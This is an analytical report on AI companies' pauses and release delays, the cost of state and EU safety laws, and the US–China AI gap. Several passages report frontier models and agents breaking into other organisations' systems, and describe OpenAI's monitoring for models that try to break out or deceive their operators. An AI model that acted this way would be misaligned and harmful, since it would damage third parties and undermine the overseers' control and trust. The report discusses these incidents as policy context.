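Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

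Some evidence suggests the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month". A company can get into legal trouble for false statements in such a filing, and even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. But the filing doesn't rule out the commenter's theory, because a real delay can also be convenient.

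Anthropic has a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, but safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction can be hard to draw. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful.

### What the delays cost

Six weeks is a long delay, given that the median model leads Epoch's index for about seven weeks. But Anthropic may lose less than that suggests. It is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay. It has also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

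How much the 14-day wait slows Anthropic depends on how often it releases models that advance the frontier. Its Opus models came out 42 to 111 days apart, so 14 days would be about an eighth to a third of the time between releases. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which looks for signs that a model is trying to break out or deceive its operators, adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this burden lasts as long as the monitoring continues.

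A company short of computing power could lose less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. Around the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The shortage doesn't explain the August pause, which had an obvious cause in the Hugging Face attack, but it may have made Altman more willing to consider another one.

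Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but it is hard to tell whether this means investors expected the delay to cost the company little or even to help it. Investors could already have read about the delay in the October filing, and Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

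Rivals seem to have gained from at least one of the earlier delays. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. The index scores are consistent with this, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back, and Claude Fable 5 only roughly matched GPT-5.5 Pro's score in June. But Amodei has an interest in describing his company's sacrifices as large, and nobody knows how Mythos would have scored or sold if Anthropic had made it generally available in February.

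It is too early to say whether anyone gained from the autumn delays, because a pause in training affects the models a company releases months later. The delays also partly overlapped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. If so, neither lost much ground to the other, though Google, Meta and xAI could still benefit.

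Anthropic may have found it easier to slow down because OpenAI had done so first. That would fit the stag hunt, in which each company is willing to be careful if it expects the other to be. But Anthropic hasn't given OpenAI's pauses as a reason, and both companies had seen their own models break into other organisations' systems.

### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that good practices also spread through published research, recruitment and public pressure. If he is right, some costly precautions should start at one company and then spread to others that would not otherwise have adopted them.

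Embedded evaluators are the best recent example. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month called for similar steps across the industry. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome outside scrutiny, since its agents had attacked another company two months earlier, but those reasons don't explain why it made the same promise so soon after Anthropic.

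The promise spread, but thezvi, who calls it an excellent commitment, reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. A race to the top may therefore work better for precautions that don't expose a company's secrets.

Published safety frameworks are an older example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. California later required them by law. Anthropic's framework may have influenced what the other companies wrote, but government pressure could explain much of the spread.

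A copied framework can also be much weaker than the original. thezvi notes that Anthropic has one framework written to comply with California's law and a separate policy that it actually follows. thezvi worries that a less willing company could satisfy such rules without changing much.

Amodei says that rivals copy the practices recruits praise, but his evidence is mostly his own experience. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise these practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits really want. Rivals might still copy them, but the effect would fade once they noticed that the practices didn't help them hire anyone.

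Looser commitments may also spread from one company to another. Ten months after OpenAI added its clause about rivals, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI, and the two policies work differently. But anyone who cites the spread of safety frameworks as evidence of a race to the top should also treat this change as possible evidence of a race to the bottom.

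A better test would track how a precaution spreads between companies when it slows them down or costs them money and no government has requested it. If the companies that lost the most recruits or customers to the first adopter were the quickest to adopt the precaution themselves, that would support Amodei's explanation. If all the companies adopted it within weeks of a scare that affected them all, the scare would be the more likely cause.

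### Separating rivalry from other causes

Surveys can't settle whether competition makes companies careless. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought practical precautions would cut the chance of "competitive dynamics" causing a catastrophe by late 2030 from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%. But the definition they read included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their ratings assumed the effect that would need testing.

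The usual explanations for fast releases do make different predictions, at least in principle.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Tests get shorter when a competitor catches up or announces a launch |
| Customer demand | Launches follow orders and customer requests, whatever competitors do |
| Need for capital | Launches cluster before funding rounds and share sales |
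| Easier engineering | Models come out more often, but the company tests each new capability as thoroughly as before |

Several of these explanations often apply at once. Anthropic was facing rival launches and closing a funding round when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if it had rushed the release instead, either could have been the reason. They also overlap, because investors may pay more for a company that is ahead of its rivals.

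To distinguish racing from other reasons for an early launch, researchers would need to know when the company finished training each model, when testers got access and finished their work, and when managers first set a launch date. They would also need to know which planned tests the company shortened or dropped, and what its managers believed about their rivals at the time. If a company moved a launch earlier within days of news about a competitor, with no change in orders or funding, that would be strong evidence of racing. The evidence would be stronger still if the lost days came out of testing rather than engineering.

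Most of this information is in companies' internal calendars and messages. Embedded evaluators could collect it if their access included launch planning, and they could publish how long the tests lasted without revealing how a model works. The same records would also show whether a company that said it had delayed training had actually planned to start on the earlier date.

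## How much would safety rules slow AI companies?

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed would probably delay a new frontier model by a few weeks at most. They mainly require companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and none requires official approval before a release. A rule that did require approval could delay a release by months.

People who say that regulation slows AI companies down may have any of four costs in mind:

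- staff and paperwork, including testers, lawyers and auditors;
- delay, while a finished model waits for release;
- capability given up, when a company restricts a model or spends computing power on safeguards;
- uncertainty, when state laws differ or keep changing.

A rich company can absorb the burden of some safety rules much more easily than the burden of others. For example, it can hire more lawyers to handle extra legal work, but it can't recover two months spent waiting for a permit.

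### What the laws require

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and put the heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. New York and Illinois have copied most of these requirements.

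| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

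New York's law was originally stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment the following March removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have banned such releases and required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down in place before they began training it.

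The European Union's extra duties start at a tenth of the American computing threshold. The European think tank interface reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. These companies must run state-of-the-art tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The EU doesn't require approval before a release either. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model or order its recall, as the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that releases a model too early therefore takes a bigger risk in Europe than in California.

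### Staff and paperwork

The official cost estimate for SB 53 covers the state's spending. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including eight staff. The bill's supporters told legislators that it required little beyond what large companies were already doing voluntarily. If so, the law adds only the cost of the extra work, since the companies would have paid for most of the tests anyway.

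The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft of the duties for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society wanted tougher rules and made the estimate before the EU settled the final text.

Some estimates are much higher. The European Commission expected the AI Act to add 6–10% to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But high-risk systems, such as hiring software, can be cheap to build. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate that bringing one high-risk system into compliance costs roughly $600,000, plus $100,000 a year. The initial cost is 6% of a $10 million project but 0.06% of a $1 billion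 one, so the Commission's percentages don't apply to frontier models.

None of these numbers deserves much confidence. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take, but this method may not be more reliable.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

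The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety laws cost too little to decide the race. He reasons as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. A large company might need $25 million to do the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add up to a thousandth.
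3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs overall.
4. The next round of laws, with outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.
5. America has about ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2% more, an American company can afford a model 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8, times as big as China's best.

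Alexander's figure for training cost looks too high. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts training programmes for 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. It puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at almost $40 billion, which falls within Alexander's range. He may therefore be comparing the cost of a year of tests with that of a data centre that will train several models.

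The table repeats his calculation for cheaper training runs. The $250 million column treats the companies' 1% as a fixed sum, calculated from a $25 billion run.

| Cost of training | Extra cost if compliance takes $25 million | American advantage left | Extra cost if compliance takes $250 million | American advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5% | 9.5 times | 50% | 6.7 times |
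| $2 billion | 1.25% | 9.9 times | 12.5% | 8.9 times |
| $25 billion | 0.1% | 10 times | 1% | 9.9 times |

The 50% figure is hard to believe because it would require a company to spend more than twelve times the combined budgets of METR and Apollo on complying with laws that mostly require disclosure. Even at 50%, the American advantage would be nearly sevenfold. Alexander's conclusion about money would therefore hold even if his estimate of training costs were badly wrong.

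His estimate of delay is weaker. He says that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, an extra cost of *c* sets a company back by

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

where *T* is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth. An extra cost of 2% then comes to only three to six days, and 10% to between two and four weeks. But a rule that makes a company wait 60 days costs it 60 days, however cheap the paperwork is. Alexander's 1% is supposed to include delay, but it comes from unnamed employees who were thinking about mild laws. He also admits that he doesn't know the exact details of the next round, so his second 1% is a guess.

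### Delay before release

SB 53 lets a company publish its safety report on the day it releases the model, so the law causes a delay only if the report isn't ready. A company as slow as Google was with its safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now have to delay a model by about three weeks or start writing earlier. It could probably write most of the report while testing the model.

Incident reports and Illinois' audits don't delay releases either. The audit checks once a year whether the company is following the law, and the company can still release its next model after a bad result. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer must file a statement about its ownership and pay a fee before operating a frontier model in the state, but the regulator doesn't assess whether the model is safe.

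China, which has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023, provides some evidence of how long approval takes in practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, and that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. The Baidu figure comes from Chinese media, and the company may have used the time to improve its chatbot. Still, the first companies to go through an American licensing system could also face long waits.

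### Capability given up

SB 53 makes companies comply with their own frameworks. Like the other state laws, it doesn't limit what a model can do. If a company's framework says it will withhold a dangerous model, releasing that model could lead to a fine. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore lead a careful company to give up some capability, though a careless one can avoid this by promising less.

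European law could cost companies more, since it requires them to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. OpenAI's new monitoring gives an idea of the possible scale. Running a monitored model takes 20% more computing power, while Alexander allows only 2% for all safety rules, although his figure is a percentage of training costs. OpenAI adopted the monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so regulation didn't cause this expense.

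### Is there a patchwork?

Two law firms disagree about whether the state laws form the patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say Illinois added to an "emerging patchwork". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice.

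The texts of the three laws mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws share their main definitions and thresholds, and a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. Only Illinois requires an audit, but the California and New York laws don't forbid one. The extra work is largely dealing with three regulators, filing ownership statements in two states and running an internal system for whistleblowers.

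Keeping up with changes to the laws still takes work, though. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still listed New York thresholds of $100 million in computing costs and 100 deaths or injuries, which Cooley says the state had removed in March. If specialist lawyers can miss an amendment, a company can too. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements, so the laws may become less alike.

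The complaint makes more sense for companies that use AI than for those that build frontier models. Alexander gives the example of Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to check it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks such laws could do more damage than safety tests in a race with China, because they discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI. A single national law on frontier safety would not remove that burden unless it also overrode state laws on discrimination.

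### What economists have found in other industries

The most careful evidence that regulation reduces innovation comes from France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen compared firms on either side of that threshold. Firms just below it were less likely to produce patents, and increased their innovation less when demand in their export markets grew. A likely reason is that a successful new product would have forced them to hire more people and so face the extra rules. In the economists' model, the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%.

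The French result doesn't apply directly to frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the $500 million threshold, so they can't avoid the state laws by staying small. A company with $450 million in revenue might hesitate to cross the threshold, but the extra documents would be a weak reason to turn down $50 million in sales. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced minor innovations but not radical ones.

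Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have done more harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States, and found that the European companies raised less money after the law took effect. An early version of their paper estimated that the number of deals fell by about 18%.

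These studies are strong evidence that a broad rule can hurt small firms. But GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including people who made apps in their spare time, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of companies that can afford enormous training runs.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that digital regulation is not the main reason Europe lags behind America in technology. As Abiri summarizes her case, Europe's bigger problems are shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Her argument supports privacy and competition law but not regulation in general, since several of those problems result from regulation. It is compatible with the French study, which found that labour rules caused harm.

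Abiri goes further and claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation. One of his examples is a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision, which cut their time to market by 40%. But that is compared with Britain's normal authorization process, so the example shows that a quicker approval process helps, not that firms move faster with an approval process than without one. Firms that completed the tests also attracted 6.6 times as much later investment as others, but they may have been better firms to begin with. His other main example is IBM, which reported that it cleared data for use in AI about 60% faster after adopting shared standards for recording where the data came from, but these were industry standards rather than laws.

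### When rules could cost much more

Opponents of regulation have a better case about future laws than about present ones. Legislators can keep adding duties, each of which seems minor on its own. Illinois revived the yearly audit requirement less than four months after New York dropped it. Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits at least as strict, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a single state can raise the standard for everyone.

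Audits could also slow companies if there are too few auditors. When California considered requiring audits in SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" would need time to grow. A shortage would be a minor problem for yearly audits, but it could delay all of a company's models if every release needed an auditor's approval.

Small firms are mostly exempt for now. In California, a developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic report on each model, but not a framework. A licensing system with the same thresholds would spare small firms too. A system that covered every company adapting a frontier model for its own customers would be much more like GDPR. Cooley already advises companies that substantially retrain such models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

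The table gives the likely delay from each type of rule. Nobody has measured how long any of the American laws has delayed a release.

| Type of rule | Likely delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and test results | None to three weeks | Guess, with Google's late document as the upper end |
| Report incidents | None | Follows from the laws, which set deadlines only after an incident |
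| Yearly audit | None directly, though it takes up staff time | Guess, since Illinois' audits don't start until 2028 |
| Outside tests before release | Days to months | Guess, based on press reports of how long OpenAI gave its testers |
| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | 14 days at Anthropic now; 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal | The waits are fixed, but their effect on overall progress is a guess |
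| Government approval before release | Weeks to six months | Reported for China; a guess for the United States |
| Pause in training | As long as the pause lasts, minus any progress from other research | The length is fixed, but the amount of progress is a guess |

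## Would slowing American companies give China the lead?

A modest slowdown would probably shorten the American lead over China without ending it. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers also learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too if American companies did. But nobody knows by how much, and if they barely slowed, a year or more of American restraint could give them the lead.

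### How far behind is China?

The most widely used estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at that level. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

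Estimates from 2026 vary more. In April, the US government's AI testing centre judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model, in a popular ranking of chatbots, and Axios wrote that the American lead might have collapsed. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reported that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and its companies fight distillation. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gives the lowest recent figure, two to three months, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

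Some of the disagreement comes from the timing of releases. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap shrinks on the day a strong Chinese model appears and then grows until the next one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 also distinguishes two kinds of gap. The usual kind is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. A decision about slowing down depends on the second, but nearly all published estimates are of the first.

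Other estimates compare scores, which are even harder to use. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in July, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On a different index, which Tom's Hardware quoted in November, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. A government can't work out from either percentage how many months an American company could lose and still be ahead. Even a fixed number of points is hard to convert into time. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, have trailed closed models by an average of four months and eight points. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months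 apart.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese models as especially weak in cybersecurity, the skill that made Anthropic's Mythos alarming. This weakness may not last. In June, a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

Estimates based on release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but the direction of the error is fairly clear.

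### How Chinese companies follow American ones

Distillation has become more useful as training methods have changed. American companies now use more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These techniques find solutions by trial and error, which a competitor can skip by collecting the solutions and training on them. In one test, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

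In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report from Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distilled abilities can also spread inside China, because once one Chinese developer has copied an American model, others can distil from the copy.

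These numbers come from a company that wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and they measure how many messages were sent, not how much any model improved as a result. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's progress and credits changes to the model's design. Graylin says that most AI companies, including American ones, distil from one another, and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China.

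Chinese companies can follow American ones in ways other than distillation. ChinaTalk's analysis compares the Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data or practice tasks for far less, because their makers sell them more widely once the leaders have paid for early access. It can also benefit from methods that spies have stolen.

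Sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to reproduce it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had built the model. DeepSeek still released R1, a model of the same type, four months later. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months.

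Chinese developers also depend on American chips. These will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and the largest share of the supply is rented in data centres abroad. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, but they could keep renting chips, perhaps more cheaply. Only a separate restriction, such as the November rule on overseas data centres, would change that. Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the release could now slip to early 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The forecasts of delays at both companies come from unnamed people.

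### How much is following worth?

ChinaTalk says the best estimate so far comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The institute calculates that this should put America about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments.

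Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of computing power accounts for a little over three months of the gap in this calculation. Distillation therefore helps as much as two doublings, or having four times as many chips. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to the one Epoch AI observes.

The estimate depends heavily on the first number, though. The AI Futures Project has put the American advantage at five times. Using the same conversion, a fivefold advantage predicts a lead of only about 7.5 months, hardly more than the observed gap, so distillation would explain very little. The smaller ratio compares whole countries and the larger one compares leading companies, so the larger one seems more relevant to who builds the best model.

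ChinaTalk's own numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. If the true gap is nine months once unreleased models are included, then following accounts for only four of the 13 months. But ChinaTalk suggests that following is worth more than 6.5 months, because it covers more than distillation. For that to be consistent with a nine-month gap, America's advantages would otherwise have to give it a lead of more than 15 months, yet ChinaTalk puts that lead at 13 to 14.

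Chinese companies might use their chips more efficiently than American companies do, in which case less of their progress would depend on America. DeepSeek has found important ways to save computing power. But ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much of Chinese companies' progress, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and China's innovations spread to American companies too.

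### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk's analysis applies these estimates to two kinds of restraint. The first limits what companies can use to build models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The analysis concludes that America would lose part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, since each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, America would lose only about three months of its lead if it gave up half of its computing power, and 6.5 months if it gave up three quarters. There is no similar rule for limits on automated research, and they could reduce the lead much more if such research is about to speed up sharply.

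The second kind lets companies keep building but makes them hold each model back longer for testing. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. The American models on sale would be older, but the American lead in models built, including unreleased ones, might stay the same or even grow. American companies would lose some revenue, though according to the analysis it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

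This second argument is weaker if American companies have already stopped distillation. They now hide more of their models' reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. If these measures last, holding models back would take much less away from China. ChinaTalk doubts they will. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign middlemen, and researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't hide the steps a model takes when it writes and tests code, which Chinese companies seem to have copied most. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) also says that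 technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill.

The analysis acknowledges that estimates of the value of distillation vary a lot and that nobody knows what form a slowdown would take. It concludes only that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

### An illustration

How much a slowdown would shrink America's lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from following America. Suppose, as a made-up example, that America leads by seven months and its companies work at half speed for a year, so they make six months of progress. If China's pace doesn't depend on America's, China makes 12 months of progress and the lead falls to one month. If half of China's progress depends on following America, that part also slows to half speed, so China makes nine months of progress and the lead falls to four months.

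In general, the lead that remains is

*L* − *T* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)

where *L* is the lead at the start in months, *T* is how long the slowdown lasts, *s* is America's speed as a fraction of normal, and *d* is the share of China's progress that depends on following. A negative number in the table means that China is ahead.

| Share of China's progress that depends on America | Lead after one year at half speed | Lead after two years at half speed |
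|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | −5 months |
| A quarter | 2.5 months | −2 months |
| Half | 4 months | 1 month |
| Three quarters | 5.5 months | 4 months |

A complete halt for one year gives the same results as two years at half speed.

Half is a plausible share, but it may be too high. If American companies stopped completely, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that Chinese companies relying only on their own computing power would take 13 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, which corresponds to a share of half. If Chinese companies kept gaining as much from following as they do now, they would take 6.5 months, which corresponds to a share of zero. The truth is probably somewhere between, because they could keep learning from existing American models for a while but would have less and less to copy as they caught up. The AI Futures Project's guesses, mentioned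 earlier, imply a share of between a third and two thirds.

The formula also treats the share as constant, but it could change during the slowdown. A Chinese company that is far behind can make progress by distilling stronger models, but once it catches up, it has to do its own research.

### Why a small slowdown could still be dangerous

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The best argument for taking that literally is recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI that does its own research makes progress three times as fast, and one country builds it four months before the other. When the second country starts, it is still four months behind, but the first has used those months to make 12 months of progress at today's speed. A 90-day wait, like the one Amodei wants the law to require, would then mean losing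 nine months of progress at today's speed.

If a lead in AI began to compound, America would benefit if its companies reached that point first, as they would on present trends. The danger is that a slowdown would use up their lead just before then. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, doubt that the advantage would last. They argue that a durable lead requires exponential growth, while technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow even an AI that could improve itself. If they are right, the second country would catch up once the first hit those limits. But before then, a few months of very fast progress could matter a great deal, for example in cyberattacks.

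Another worry is that China could become more independent. The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one Chinese outlet reported that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would rarely let ByteDance overtake. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower". If American safeguards push more Chinese companies towards original research, the safeguards may widen the American lead now but increase the downside of a later slowdown, because China would move up the table above.

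Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might partly replace the lost overseas computing power by 2027, but they expected the gap to widen first. Qian also finds that China's other supposed advantages are smaller than they look. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at the leading American companies. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chinese companies mostly train on the same largely Western internet as everyone else.

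Finally, an authoritarian government might use a lead in AI to make that lead permanent. Voters in a democracy with such a dangerous advantage could at least remove their leaders. Amodei fears that China, if it were ahead, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, and that its developers would take risks with the control of AI that American developers are trying to avoid. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, presents a scenario for 2028 in which China is close to the frontier because the United States has loosened its chip controls or failed to build on its lead. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a country with the best model may still lack.

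### Is there anything to win?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI development isn't a race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint, so any lead could be lost. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Few of the politicians who talk about winning say they want any of that. Even if they did, many Chinese nuclear weapons aren't connected to networks, so a superior AI might not be able to disable them.

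Trying to win could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report that warned Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or American interests if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. A very large American lead could convince Beijing that its chance to act was running out, even though such a lead is supposed to make the United States safer.

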